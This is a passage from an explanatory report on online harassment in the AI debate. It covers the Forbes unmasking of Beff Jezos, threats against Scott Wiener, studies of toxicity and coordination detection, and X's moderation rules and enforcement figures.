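The article's two main critics contradict each other about how much influence Verdon and e/acc had. Solana said Verdon had "so little influence or power" and called e/acc a "plucky" community built around memes. Verdon told Fridman that executives and AI companies "really cared what our community thought" about their next moves. He may have been exaggerating, but Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan had both endorsed his movement, and the commerce secretary warned against it that same month.

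Verdon's business was a stronger reason for naming him. He was campaigning against AI regulation as Beff Jezos while running Extropic, and because he had kept the two apart in public, his readers could not tell that he stood to gain. Pirate Wires made the same kind of argument about Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan seven months later, and the principle applies to both men. Forbes could have addressed much of this concern by reporting that Beff Jezos had founded an AI hardware start-up and leaving out his name, though readers would then have had to take the magazine's word for it.

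Verdon's case for anonymity also deserves some weight. He had worked at Alphabet's secretive research division, where he could not discuss his projects even with other Google employees. An anonymous account let him try out ideas and have people judge them without regard to his job or record. He feared his opponents would now know "where to apply pressure to silence me". An AI safety researcher with a nervous employer might want a pseudonym for the same reasons.

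In Verdon's case, the fear did not come true. The day after the article appeared, he posted a photograph of himself under his real name, which The New Atlantis reproduced. Extropic announced $14.1 million in funding that month, though investors may have committed the money earlier. By December 30, Fortune (2023) had reported his defence of billionaires, using both his real name and his pseudonym. It is unknown whether other anonymous accelerationists became more careful.

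The Forbes article was doxxing by the usual definition. Fridman was less sure, because he had thought the word meant revealing where somebody lives. Solana thought arguing over the word distracted from whether people have a right to speak anonymously. He was right, but this also weakens his own headline, "Forbes Has Doxed Beff Jezos", because calling the article a dox does not settle whether Forbes should have published it. Revealing a name is also much less dangerous than revealing a home address, and neither Solana nor Verdon complained that Forbes had printed a home address.

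### The backlash against the reporter

Solana called the article a "hit job" and accused Baker-White of "reputational extortion". He claimed she had exposed Verdon in order to frighten every anonymous poster who sided with Andreessen and Tan, and urged people in technology to stop talking to those "who want to destroy us". He also criticised her colleague Alex Konrad, who had contributed to the article and defended it on X. The column resembled the posts against effective altruists two weeks before, except that Solana attacked a reporter by name.

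One of Solana's complaints was fair. Forbes had described Nick Land as a father of modern accelerationism discredited by "his embrace of racism and the alt-right", and Solana objected that nothing Verdon had posted was racist. Land belongs in any history of accelerationism, but his views are poor evidence of Verdon's. Solana's charge about Baker-White's motives was weaker. He had seen some of her emails but quoted nothing from them to show that she wanted to scare anyone, and he conceded that he did not think the exposure was "personal".

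Deana (2023), in *e/acc memelord Beff Jezos, doxxed*, wrote that Forbes was getting backlash both for the doxxing and for "general tech fear-mongering". Deana also highlighted an admission by Verdon, one of e/acc's founders, that his Beff Jezos persona on X was over the top partly because "it's what gets algorithmically amplified".

Some users also expressed their anger through Community Notes, where X users write corrections to posts and rate one another's drafts. Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2023) preserves a note accusing Forbes of "doxing", with links to Wikipedia and two antivirus companies, and shows that one user rated it helpful on December 2. A second Birdwatch Archive record has a note correcting a user who implied that Verdon agreed to the interview before Forbes knew who he was. Neither record shows whether X displayed the note, so they are evidence of what a handful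 of users thought, not of a mass campaign.

There is no count of the hostile replies Baker-White received and no published report of a threat against her. It is also unclear how much of the backlash came from e/acc accounts. Solana was plainly sympathetic, but he called e/acc a "funny, technologically progressive meme" and did not claim to belong to it. Some e/acc supporters very likely joined in, given that Forbes had just exposed their founder.

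### The threats against Scott Wiener

In 2020 Wiener proposed a bill, SB 145, to change the rules of California's sex offender registry. Under the existing law, if an adult had vaginal sex with a teenager who was over 14 and less than ten years younger, a judge could decide whether the adult had to register. Registration was automatic for oral or anal sex, so the law was harsher on young gay couples. The bill gave judges the same discretion in both cases and did not legalise sex with minors.

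Followers of QAnon, a conspiracy theory in which Donald Trump is secretly fighting a ring of powerful child abusers, believed that it did. In *California state senator faces anti-Semitic, homophobic attacks, death threats*, Sales (2020) reported that Wiener had received death threats and that people had called him a pedophile thousands of times. Wiener also said that someone had posted his home address. Much of the abuse was about his being gay and Jewish. Senator Ted Cruz repeated the false description of the bill, writing that California Democrats "believe we need more adults having sex with children", and Donald Trump Jr. made a similar claim.

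In a report by the public broadcaster KQED, carried by KHSU (2020), Wiener estimated that he had received more than 500 death threats since introducing the bill. One person threatened to behead him and send his head to his mother. The total is Wiener's own figure, but he posted screenshots at the time that showed the wording of some messages and where they had appeared.

Wiener informed the police and asked Instagram and Facebook to take down the posts and accounts, with little effect. One doctored anti-Semitic picture of him disappeared from Instagram, but threats soon appeared on Reddit. Wiener thought the companies should do more about hate speech, but said, "I'm not saying they should be the thought police", and had no immediate plans for a law. He told Sales that abuse followed whatever he posted, which made posting harder, and that he had to be careful about tagging colleagues in case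 it spread to them. He stayed in politics and said the experience had not discouraged him.

Two years later, in June 2022, someone emailed Wiener's staff to say there were bombs in his house and office. Watermark reported that police took dogs to his San Francisco home and his Sacramento offices. KTVU's *California senator receives death threat, sex obscenities* adds that he had to wait outside for several hours. According to SFist (2022), police found no bombs and kept the investigation open. In December, the San Francisco Standard, a local news outlet, received another email that listed his home address, claimed there were bombs there and threatened a shooting at his Capitol office.

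BuzzFeed News reported that Wiener attributed the December threat to "homophobic lies" promoted by the conservative commentator Charlie Kirk and the Republican congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene. Metro Weekly (2022) reports that he also blamed disinformation on social media. He had criticised Kirk and Greene the week before, and the email's insults fit his explanation. He told KQED that his work on criminal justice was another reason for the threats. The motive is much clearer than the culprit, because none of these reports identifies the sender of either bomb threat, even with emails and police searches on record.

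Wiener introduced SB 1047 fourteen months after the second bomb threat. The timing of a death threat against him in the summer of 2024 would, on its own, have been weak evidence that it came from the bill's opponents. If, for illustration, he was getting ten threats a month over his older causes and one a month over AI, a threat that gave no reason would have had a one in eleven chance of being about AI. A mention of SB 1047 would be stronger evidence that a threat was about AI, but it would not show that the sender supported e/acc.

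Famous people spread false descriptions of both bills. By Wiener's count, hundreds of death threats accompanied those in 2020, but nobody has reported any following the 2024 claim about jailing developers. The most likely reason is that someone who believes a politician wants to harm children will be angrier than someone who believes he wants to burden start-ups.

### Accusations in both directions

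The dispute between the philosopher Émile P. Torres and some effective altruists is much harder to judge. In November 2022, a pseudonymous article accused Torres, a leading critic of the movement, of harassing people and misrepresenting effective altruists' views. In *The “Mark Fuentes” Article Is Libelous*, Torres denies this and alleges a two-year "coordinated campaign" of harassment and threats of violence. The pseudonymous author condemned any threats and denied knowing who ran the accounts that sent them. Torres's case about who wrote the article relies heavily on matching screenshots and the timing of new accounts. These suggest that some of the material had a common source, but do not prove who wrote the article or made the threats.

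The threats against Wiener were far more severe than anything reported about Helen Toner, Hendrycks or Jacob Coxon. Part of the gap may be because threats against him were more likely to be recorded. Wiener was an elected official, with staff who read his email, police who sent dogs, and reporters who printed his statements. A junior AI researcher without that support may just delete a threat sent in a private message. But Toner, Hendrycks and Coxon all had access to reporters and could have made such threats public.

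People on both sides have paid more attention to harm done to their own side. Pirate Wires defended the anonymity of an AI founder whose readers did not know about his company, then published a long article about Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan. The twenty screenshots on LessWrong and Johnston's 10,000 tweets leave out any insults that AI safety supporters sent in return, so they cannot show which side was more abusive.

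## Measuring hostile posts and testing for coordination

A fair comparison of the two sides needs posts that weren't selected for hostility. The closest dataset comes from *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which collected 931,640 posts from 25 subreddits (Reddit forums), from the release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, to June 15, 2026. Twenty-one of these forums exist to support AI, oppose it or argue about it. The other four are large general forums, such as those about ChatGPT and OpenAI.

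The researchers collected every post in each forum because a trial search for phrases such as "AI slop" and "luddite" had kept fewer than a third of the posts from the forums devoted to the dispute. People in those forums often express hostility through images, memes or hints. Johnston's collection of 10,000 hostile tweets relied on keywords, so it probably missed many such posts.

### What counted as toxic

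The study calls a post toxic if it is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make a reader leave the discussion. Harsh criticism of an AI company does not qualify unless it is insulting. This standard is much lower than one for harassment, because a single rude post about nobody in particular can meet it.

Three researchers labelled 766 posts by hand. They then tested several AI models against their labels and had the best one, GPT-5.4-mini, classify the rest. After they removed deleted, empty and very short posts, about 335,600 remained. In the forums devoted to the AI dispute, 30.0 per cent of posts were toxic, compared with 4.4 per cent in the general ones.

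The model missed 24 of the 112 posts the researchers labelled toxic, and ten of those 24 used sarcasm or mild derision. In the dispute forums its misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out, so the 30 per cent figure is probably about right. The model might do worse on e/acc accounts because their usual style is ironic.

### The rate on each side

The ranking of the two sides depends on how one takes the average.

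| Forums | Posts analysed | Toxic, all posts together | Toxic, average of subreddits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-AI (4) | 14,433 | 35.6% | 25.3% |
| Anti-AI (15) | 41,447 | 29.1% | 27.5% |
| Mixed (2) | 8,896 | 24.7% | 18.6% |
| General (4) | 270,869 | 4.4% | 4.4% |

Across all posts, the pro-AI side was more toxic. But one subreddit, DefendingAIArt, wrote 94 per cent of the pro-AI posts, and 37.2 per cent of its posts were toxic, compared with 9.8 per cent in the other three pro-AI forums combined. When each subreddit is weighted equally, the anti-AI side is slightly more toxic, and the differences among the three kinds of dispute forum could easily be due to chance (p = 0.70). The study therefore does not show that either side is more toxic.

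The forums differed more in their targets. In pro-AI forums, 67.2 per cent of toxic posts attacked people who oppose AI. In anti-AI forums, 46.5 per cent attacked people who support it, and many of the rest attacked AI systems and what they produce. Multiplying these shares by the toxicity rates shows that toxic attacks on AI's opponents made up about 24 per cent of all posts in pro-AI forums, while toxic attacks on its supporters made up about 14 per cent of all posts in anti-AI forums. DefendingAIArt dominates the pro-AI figure here too. Part of the gap also has an innocent explanation. People who dislike AI can direct their anger at AI systems, while people who like AI have mainly its critics to be angry with.

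None of this measures e/acc on X. The researchers did not record whether anyone supported e/acc, and much of the dispute they studied is about AI-generated art. Most of the "anti-AI people" in it are more likely to be illustrators than AI safety researchers. The researchers considered ControlProblem, a forum devoted to AI safety, but left it out because it did not fit their definition of broad public discussion.

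They also read only the titles and text of posts, not the comments. On X, a pile-on takes place mostly in replies and quotes, which reach the target directly. Artists may never see the insults posted about them in a forum of like-minded people. The Reddit figures do show that hostility is common on both sides of a related dispute, and that a rate for one group means little without a rate for the other.

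### How a crowd forms without a plan

The study found that the number of posts in the dispute forums rose by 141 per cent in March 2025, when OpenAI released a popular image generator. The toxicity rate barely moved, staying between 28.4 and 32.1 per cent from February to April. The release brought in more people without making the average post nastier, but the finding bears directly on pile-ons because the number of toxic posts still more than doubled.

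A pile-on can grow in the same way. In the Anna Brandt example, the account that mocked her had 300,000 followers, and its owner did not have to ask any of them to reply. If one follower in a thousand sends a rude remark, Brandt receives 300. Others then see the replies and add to them.

People are much more willing to join a pile-on when the target is accused of something, because an insult can then seem like a deserved punishment. *Digital Social Norm Enforcement* argues that many people join online firestorms for no material gain, out of anger at someone they believe has broken a rule. They learn of each new offence through follows and shares, and can respond easily. In November 2023, e/acc accounts and their allies could accuse effective altruists of having infiltrated OpenAI, and in 2024 they could accuse Scott Wiener of wanting to jail programmers. A reader who believed either accusation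 could feel justified in sending an angry reply.

Approval can teach people to express more outrage. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues analysed 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 Twitter users. They trained a program to recognise moral outrage, which they defined as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish. When a user's outraged tweets received twice the usual likes and shares, the user expressed 2 to 3 per cent more outrage the next day. The estimate controls for how much the user normally tweeted, their follower count and the approval their other tweets received.

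This effect is small. Someone who would have written 100 outraged tweets writes 102 or 103. It could add up over months, especially for an account with a large audience, but it is far too weak to turn a mild critic into a harasser in one evening. Brady and colleagues also found that it was weaker in users who had been tweeting for longer. An observational study cannot rule out every other cause, but two experiments with 240 people on a simulated Twitter had consistent results. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* also supports the general idea. In its experiment, changing how often people received rewards changed how quickly they posted again.

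People also copy those around them. In politically extreme networks, where outrage was more common, users responded less to likes, apparently because they could already see how others talked. If e/acc works like this, a newcomer would learn to mock "decels" mainly by watching others do it. That is a guess, since neither study looked at e/acc. Beff Jezos said his persona was over the top partly because the algorithm rewarded it, which fits the approval explanation for at least one prominent account.

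Readers may also think a crowd is angrier than it is. *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (Brady, Luo and colleagues, 2023) found that people read more outrage into tweets than the people who wrote them said they had felt. The error was larger among those who used social media more to learn about politics, and it inflated their beliefs about how hostile whole groups were. A target's honest estimate of how many replies were furious may therefore be too high.

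### Measuring reach on X

Studies of X itself are more relevant but measure something other than hostility. In *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X*, Bose (2026) compared ten accounts of optimists about AI and work with ten accounts of people worried about layoffs, to test whether the optimists got more attention. The optimists included Sam Altman and Garry Tan, one of the few people in the sample who have used the e/acc label. Bose scored each tweet by adding its likes, twice its reposts, and one and a half times its quotes.

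In a combined sample of 763 tweets, some of them from a keyword search, the optimists' average score was 4.18 times higher. Results from a keyword search alone showed no difference, and neither did a comparison on Reddit. The obvious explanation is that the optimists were more famous. Bose tried to allow for this in a subset of 96 tweets by dividing each score by the logarithm of the follower count, and still found a ratio of 2.69. But the optimists had about nine times as many followers on average, and taking the logarithm shrinks that to a difference of about 17 per cent. Dividing by the follower count instead reverses the result, with the optimists getting about a third as much engagement per follower.

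The subset was also less varied than it appears. The accounts behind the 35 worried tweets average exactly 725,000 followers, which is the count for the journalist Trung Phan, the most-followed person in that group, so all 35 tweets must be his. By the same reasoning, at least 49 of the 61 optimistic tweets came from Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, who unsurprisingly gets more likes.

Even a sound version of this study would measure reach, not hostility. In the subset, the optimists received 23 times as many replies, but nobody checked whether those replies were friendly. The optimists' large accounts could start a pile-on more easily than a junior researcher could, but they are also more likely to be targeted.

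In *Visualizing the Evolution of Twitter (X.com) Conversations*, Jess and Bayhan (2024) used replies, reposts and mentions to map conversations about ChatGPT before and after the March 2023 letter that asked AI laboratories to pause. They left out quote posts because a quote often changes the meaning of the original. This made sense for their purposes, but quoting somebody to ridicule them is one of the main ways a pile-on starts.

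They also scored the emotional tone of tweets from negative to positive, which is a poor substitute for measuring abuse. "AI could kill my children" is very negative but attacks nobody, while a cheerful joke about a researcher's face might score as positive. When Brady and colleagues compared their outrage program with one that detects negative feeling, the results correlated only weakly (0.11). Counting outrage would also miss some abuse, since someone who mocks "doomers" for fun may not be outraged.

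### Looking for a shared plan

Zhang and colleagues found a few open calls on Reddit for action against opponents. Five posts in pro-AI forums proposed steps such as reporting opponents to the site's administrators or voting together, and five posts in anti-AI forums described similar tactics. These numbers are tiny for a collection of that size, but the search was built around the names of anti-AI tools and would have missed many other such posts.

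When no such message survives, researchers look for accounts that behave too much alike. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues, 2025) used five signs: reposting the same posts, sharing the same links, using the same hashtags, writing similar text, and reposting something within ten seconds of its appearance. It compared text after removing hashtags, links and common words, and ignored tweets with fewer than four words left, a cutoff that would exclude many insults.

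Other researchers choose different settings. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) tests one method that counts shared reposts over seven days and another that looks for the same hashtags, mentions or links within five minutes. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) also compares pictures, and treats cropped or watermarked copies as the same picture. Any study of a movement that relies on memes would need to match altered copies in the same way.

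Sharing something rare is more telling than sharing something popular. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, build this into their measure by giving each item the weight

ln(1 + N/n)

where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that used the item. Among 1,000 accounts, a post that 500 of them shared has a weight of 1.1, and a post that only five shared has a weight of 5.3. Each account then becomes a list of weighted counts, and the similarity of two accounts runs from 0, for nothing in common, to 1, for identical proportions.

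A high similarity score can be weak evidence of coordination, because very active accounts share so many popular items that they look alike by chance. Silva and colleagues found that if accounts share at random, the typical similarity of two equally active accounts rises from about 0.2 when each has used ten hashtags to above 0.9 when each has used 500. In data from a Cuban campaign, two pairs of accounts both scored about 0.74. Chance would produce a score at least that high less than 1 per cent of the time for the less active pair, but more than 90 per cent of the time for the more active pair.

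### Five posts in the same minute

Timing causes the same problem, and a small calculation shows how badly it can mislead. Suppose two accounts each post ten times in a day, which has 1,440 minutes, and each post is equally likely to fall in any minute. There are 10 × 10 = 100 ways to pair a post from one account with a post from the other, and each pair has a 1 in 1,440 chance of landing in the same minute. The expected number of matches is

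100 ÷ 1,440 ≈ 0.07

Fewer than one pair of accounts in ten million would have five or more matches by chance. Anyone who found such a pair could reasonably suspect that one person ran both accounts or that their owners had agreed to post together.

Now suppose that a company fires its chief executive, and both people post their ten messages within an hour of the news. Each pair of posts now has a 1 in 60 chance of matching, so the expected number of matches is

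λ = 100 ÷ 60 ≈ 1.7

The Poisson formula, a standard approximation for counts of chance events, gives the probability of five or more:

1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6 + λ⁴/24) ≈ 0.028

So about 2.8 per cent of pairs would have at least five matches without any plan. A thousand accounts make 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500 pairs, so nearly 14,000 pairs would match this often. On a diagram with a line between every matching pair, each account would have lines to about 28 others. The diagram would look like a conspiracy even if the people running the accounts had only read the same news.

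The hostile posts about OpenAI's board in November 2023 followed the sudden news that it had fired Sam Altman. Many people could have reacted to that news in similar ways independently, so even a complete record of similar tweets from that weekend would be weak evidence of coordination.

Repetition across events is much more informative. If the same 1,000 accounts reacted to three such events, only about ten pairs would have five or more matches every time by chance, and after a fourth event there would probably be none. This assumes that a match on one occasion does not make another more likely. Two friends who live in the same city and get alerts from the same large account would break that assumption even if they weren't coordinating.

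### Dense clusters and small groups

Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, use real data to show how much the choice between these two calculations matters. They examined seven kinds of action, such as reposting and using hashtags, in 26 campaigns that platforms had already identified and labelled as information operations. They defined chance in four ways. The loosest definition scatters posts evenly over the whole period, like the 1,440-minute calculation. A second scatters them over each account's active period, and a third keeps each person's daily habits. The strictest draws times from the moments when everyone else was reacting to the same item, like the one-hour calculation.

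The signs of coordination were strong enough for practical methods to detect in 84 per cent of cases under the loosest definition and 36 per cent under the strictest. But the strictest definition can also exclude real coordination. If only two accounts in the data shared a link, their own posts are the only record of when people reacted to it, so their timing can never look unusual.

Iannucci and colleagues also found tight clusters of accounts almost everywhere, including where the clusters had little to do with the operation they were looking for. Under the loosest definition, the signal in six cases was too weak for any method to find the operation, but a standard test still detected a significantly dense cluster in all six. A diagram of tightly linked e/acc accounts would therefore not by itself be evidence of a plan, since people who like the same jokes also form clusters.

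Comparing accounts with ordinary users can remove such false alarms. An earlier study by Wang and colleagues reported that propaganda accounts from thirteen governments worked together. Pantè and colleagues tested this against ordinary accounts that had discussed the same topics at the same time. None of their 197 tests gave significant evidence that the governments were cooperating. The accounts from Qatar and from Egypt and the United Arab Emirates had looked suspiciously close, but they interacted no more than ordinary users did.

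The opposite mistake, missing a real plan, is likely when the group is small. In the Brandt story, six of the 800 accounts had planned their attack in a private chat. Iannucci and colleagues give each pair of accounts a score of −ln(p) − 1, where p is the probability that unconnected accounts would act so closely in time. Unconnected pairs average zero. For a small group of k accounts among n, practical methods need the average score within the group to exceed roughly

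√n ÷ (k − 1)

For six plotters among 800, that is 28.3 ÷ 5, or about 5.7. For thirty plotters, it is about 1. The average score across the 26 real operations was between 0.4 and 3.4, depending on the definition of chance, so Brandt's six would have to leave a clearer trace than the average operation. The rule is exact only for very large crowds, but 5.7 is far enough above 3.4 that the conclusion does not depend on an exact figure.

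Some methods would exclude the six from the analysis. Silva and colleagues drop accounts with fewer than ten relevant posts and items that fewer than ten accounts used. These filters make sense for long campaigns, but they would remove a joke shared by six people, along with nearly everyone who sent Brandt a single reply. In her case, the leaked messages revealed a plan that statistical tests would probably not have detected.

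### What a study of e/acc would need

No one has published a test of this kind on e/acc accounts. The most basic obstacle is data. Jess and Bayhan used Twitter's free academic access, which no longer exists, so researchers now have to pay. They would need original posts, replies and quotes with exact times, and some way to recover deleted posts. For the events of 2023, much of this data may be gone. X's ranking of posts would also make coordination harder to identify, because two strangers may reply to a post at about the same time only because the site showed it to both of them.

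The researchers should use dated copies of profiles to decide which accounts count as e/acc before looking at what those accounts said about anybody. Otherwise they would repeat the selection problem of the twenty LessWrong screenshots. They would also need at least two comparison groups. Technology accounts with no e/acc label that posted about the same events would help them tell e/acc behaviour from the general mood of Silicon Valley, and accounts that support AI safety would show whether AI safety supporters pile on too.

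Researchers would need to study several separate episodes, such as Altman's dismissal, the fight over SB 1047 and Jacob Coxon's resignation, plus some quiet weeks. Accounts that repeatedly appear together early in attacks on different targets, using the same unusual wording or picture, would be worth investigating. People should label a sample of posts without knowing which group wrote them, because programs miss sarcasm and readers tend to overestimate anger.

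Even then, the result would be less certain than it might look. The methods are not very accurate even on campaigns that platforms have already identified. Silva and colleagues' best version ranked a campaign account above an ordinary one about 75 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. On one Iranian campaign, six of their eight versions did worse than guessing. For e/acc, there is no confirmed list of coordinated accounts to check the results against. If a study found a group whose timing chance could not explain, researchers would still have to find out whether its members had chosen a target together or were just friends who shared posts in a group chat.

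## Platform rules and what enforcement records show

X has much of the evidence that outside researchers lack, including deleted posts, users' complaints and its moderators' decisions. It publishes its rules and some enforcement totals, but very little about individual cases. The rules permit most of the hostile posts that journalists quoted from the OpenAI and SB 1047 disputes, so X would have had little reason to remove them.

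### Four posts about Anna Brandt

X's *Abuse and Harassment* (2024) prohibits "malicious, unreciprocated targeting" of a person, especially to humiliate them. Its examples include several hostile posts in a short time, continuous hostile replies, and accounts that exist to harass someone. It also prohibits encouraging others to harass anyone. X exempts criticism of "institutions, practices and ideas" and does not promise to act on every insult.

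If someone posts the meme of the fictional researcher Anna Brandt as a street preacher once, to their own followers, X probably allows it. X forbids altered pictures that people pass off as real, but nobody would mistake this one for a photograph. If the same person tags her in it every day for a week, X could treat that as harassment. The harassment policy also bars tagging users "with malicious content", and a strict moderator might apply that rule to a single tag. But X tells users in *About offensive content* that it does not remove material merely because it may offend, or intervene in their disputes. Whether X acts against a meme therefore depends heavily on the moderator.

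Calling Brandt a "decel" is an insult that X is unlikely to punish. Its rule on hateful conduct covers attacks based on race, religion, gender, disability and similar characteristics, but not attacks based on opinions about AI.

A call to remove Brandt from a board is criticism of how she does her job, which X permits. This would also cover Beff Jezos's advice to keep effective altruists off company boards. A post telling readers to abuse Brandt until she resigns would be incitement to harass.

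In these pile-ons, only publishing a home address clearly breaks X's rules. X's *Private Content* (2024) forbids sharing someone's address without permission, and X may act even if the address is already public, because sharing it could lead to physical harm. The penalty for a first offence can be as light as having to delete the post and a temporary ban on posting.

The same policy forbids revealing an anonymous user's identity, as Forbes did with Guillaume Verdon. The current version dates from March 2024, three months after that article. It also allows people to repeat information already available elsewhere if they do so without abuse. X might now remove a post that was the first to unmask someone, but leave up a non-abusive post linking to a magazine article that had already done so.

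X's harassment policy deals poorly with the evening when Brandt received 800 replies, because it mostly concerns what each account does. The thirty people who pursued her for two weeks broke it, but most of the other 770, who each sent one rude joke, probably did not. The large account that quoted her with a laughing face had not asked anyone to act.

The rules on coordination leave a similar gap. X's *Authenticity* (2025) bars using several accounts to swarm the same post, sending bulk unsolicited replies, and organising false complaints to get someone restricted. It expressly allows people to coordinate "authentically" for or against a cause. The six plotters in Brandt's story each used one real account, so they probably complied with this policy, but they could still have broken the harassment rules if they urged one another to abuse her. X reported in its *California Terms of Service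 Report* that it had merged its older authenticity rules without changing their wording, so the prohibitions were not new.

### What changed after October 2022

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and dismissed about half of its 7,500 employees within days. In May 2024 the European Commission demanded details after X reported nearly 20 per cent fewer content moderators than in its previous report. X's *DSA Transparency Report* later listed 1,275 moderators worldwide, of whom 1,117 worked mainly in English. An English-speaking target of e/acc accounts therefore had better moderator coverage than most, but the cuts still matter because X relies much more on people than on software to judge harassment.

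The company also weakened blocking. Since November 2024, people Brandt has blocked can still read her public posts, though they can't reply to them. X argued that users had been blocking people to hide harmful posts about them, which is a reasonable concern. The old block slightly hindered casual attackers, who can now screenshot her posts and mock them publicly. Determined attackers could always get around it by logging out or opening another account.

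Twitter published some of its ranking code in 2023. The program predicted how likely a reader was to react to a post in various ways, and added up the predictions with different weights:

score = 0.5 × P(like) + 1 × P(repost) + 13.5 × P(reply) + …

In Twitter's 2023 ranking formula, a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like, and the formula did not separate angry replies from friendly ones. A predicted complaint to Twitter had a weight of −369, which could greatly lower the ranking of a post that many readers were likely to report. Mockery that provoked arguments but few complaints would rank well. X has since revised its ranking. In a risk assessment for the EU, X (2025) acknowledged that its recommendations can amplify posts, and that a post that breaks the rules stays eligible for amplification until its systems flag it. A pile-on can be over before that happens.

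Since 2023, anyone with a paid subscription has been able to get the blue checkmark that Twitter once gave to prominent people whose identity it had confirmed, so a checkmark is now poor evidence of who runs a hostile account. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly because the paid checkmarks misled users, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*. Subscribers' replies also rank higher, so Brandt would tend to see paying attackers first.

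Community Notes, which Twitter extended worldwide in December 2022, can help a target when the attack rests on a false claim. X displays a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. A note could have explained what SB 1047's perjury clause meant, but it can't correct a post that makes no factual claim, such as a laughing face.

In June 2024, X stopped showing who had liked other people's posts, which may have protected some of the people who sympathise with the target of a pile-on. X said one reason for the change was that users may have censored themselves for fear of how others would react. An OpenAI employee, for example, could now like a post by Helen Toner without colleagues noticing. But the change also hides who approved of an attack, which makes it harder to study how a pile-on forms.

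### Tools on Bluesky, Reddit and Discord

On X, Brandt can mute or block accounts, hide replies and limit who may answer her, but she cannot remove her post from a stranger's mocking quote. On Bluesky, a smaller network with a similar design, she can remove it, which leaves the stranger's words up without her post beneath them. A Bluesky block also stops the two accounts from seeing each other's posts while logged in. She can also subscribe to a list that blocks many accounts at once, though whoever compiles it may include people who have merely disagreed with her.

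Like X, Bluesky puts some content behind an extra click. *Bluesky issues its first transparency report*, carried by BusinessGhana (2026), reports that complaints per thousand monthly users fell 50.9 per cent during 2025. The extra click may have helped, but Bluesky also removed 2.44 million accounts and pieces of content that year, far more than the year before. People may also have stopped bothering to complain.

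Reddit gives much of the power over a forum to its volunteer moderators, who can delete insults, ban the people who wrote them and lock a discussion before it gets worse. They can act faster than the company if they choose to. A forum whose moderators enjoy mocking "doomers" offers Brandt no protection, and she would have to appeal to Reddit's staff. Someone she blocks can't reply to her but can still start a new discussion about her.

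Discord consists largely of separate chat groups, many of them private. Brandt can block people, refuse private messages from strangers, and rely on a group's moderators to remove troublemakers. None of this helps if people are planning an attack in a group she has never joined. She can't report messages she can't see, so Discord may never learn about the plan unless a member of that group reports it.

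### The complaint figures

X's most recent worldwide figures found for this period cover July to December 2024. They come from X's *Global Transparency Report H2 2024*.

| Rule | Complaints from users | Posts removed or labelled | Accounts suspended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse and harassment | 69,006,045 | 1,489,317 | 937,892 |
| Hateful conduct | 56,644,189 | 6,068,219 | 2,326 |
| Violent content | 23,961,009 | 1,835,973 | 89,866 |
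| Private content | 8,979,107 | 32,543 | 2,188 |

X acted on one post for every 46 complaints about harassment and one for every 276 about private content. These ratios don't measure how often complaints succeed, because many people may report the same post and some complaints are false. X blamed malicious reporting for a rise in two other categories. It may also act on a post under a different rule from the one the user chose. X (2025) says its figures for India count such actions under the rule it enforced. A death threat that Brandt reported as harassment could be counted as violent content.

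The phrase "removed or labelled" does not show how many harassment posts X removed. The report combines removals for harassment and hateful conduct into one total of 1,114,206. Even if all of them were for harassment, X must have left at least 375,000 of the 1.49 million harassment posts online with a label. A label can limit how many people see a post, which may be enough to stop a pile-on from growing, but the target can still find it.

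X seems to have been more lenient in the second half of 2024 than in the first. Its *Global Transparency Report H1 2024* recorded 224,129,805 complaints of all kinds, and Digiday reported that 36.47 per cent of them, or about 81.7 million, concerned abuse and harassment. Harassment complaints therefore fell by about 16 per cent in the second half. Social Media Today calculated that action against posts fell by 43 per cent and suspensions by 15 per cent, and suspected that X was giving users more leeway. A higher share of duplicate or unfounded complaints could also explain the drop in enforcement, and two reports are too few to tell.

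The European figures give a better idea of how X finds harassment. In the six months covered by its DSA report, X removed about 104,000 posts for abuse and harassment in EU countries after users complained, and about 250 on its own initiative. Its software removed more than 120,000 posts for violent speech without any complaint. Software can often recognise a threat from its wording, but whether a joke is harassment depends on who receives it and how often, so X will probably do nothing about a pile-on that nobody reports.

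Reporting a pile-on does not guarantee that a moderator will review it carefully. If the 1,275 moderators had divided up all 182 million complaints from late 2024, each would have had more than 770 a day, even working every day. The staff count may come from a different year, but no plausible correction would let moderators read every complaint carefully.

### Why totals cannot identify e/acc posts

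Nobody can tell from these numbers whether X acted against any e/acc account. X does not sort its totals by political movement, target or event, and even a large pile-on would account for a tiny share of six months of complaints on every subject. If all 800 people who replied to Brandt had been reported ten times each, those 8,000 complaints would be about one in every 8,600 harassment complaints in that half-year.

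The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), its main law on online platforms, requires companies to send a short statement about each moderation decision to a public database. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined 630 million of these statements from the second half of 2025. The statements leave out personal details, and researchers cannot use them to identify the post or user concerned.

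X's entries are even less useful. Trujillo and colleagues found that X submitted statements only about illegal content, and that almost all of its 218,000 entries concerned synthetic media, with only a few dozen about text. X separately reported nearly 21 million actions to enforce its own rules over the same months, but the database contains none of them. The European Commission says that 99 per cent of moderation decisions across all platforms in the first half of 2025 enforced the companies' own terms. If X removed an insulting post about Jacob Coxon or Paul Christiano under its harassment policy, the database is unlikely to include the removal.

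The summary reports have improved, although they still give only totals. A new common template lets readers compare platforms on categories such as "cyber violence", as the European Commission points out, and Trujillo and colleagues rated X's report among the best of the eight they examined. *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes an August 2026 update that lets users check whether X has restricted their posts. The update helps the person who wrote a post, but it does not tell the person attacked in the post whether X restricted it.

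### Legal duties in the EU and Britain

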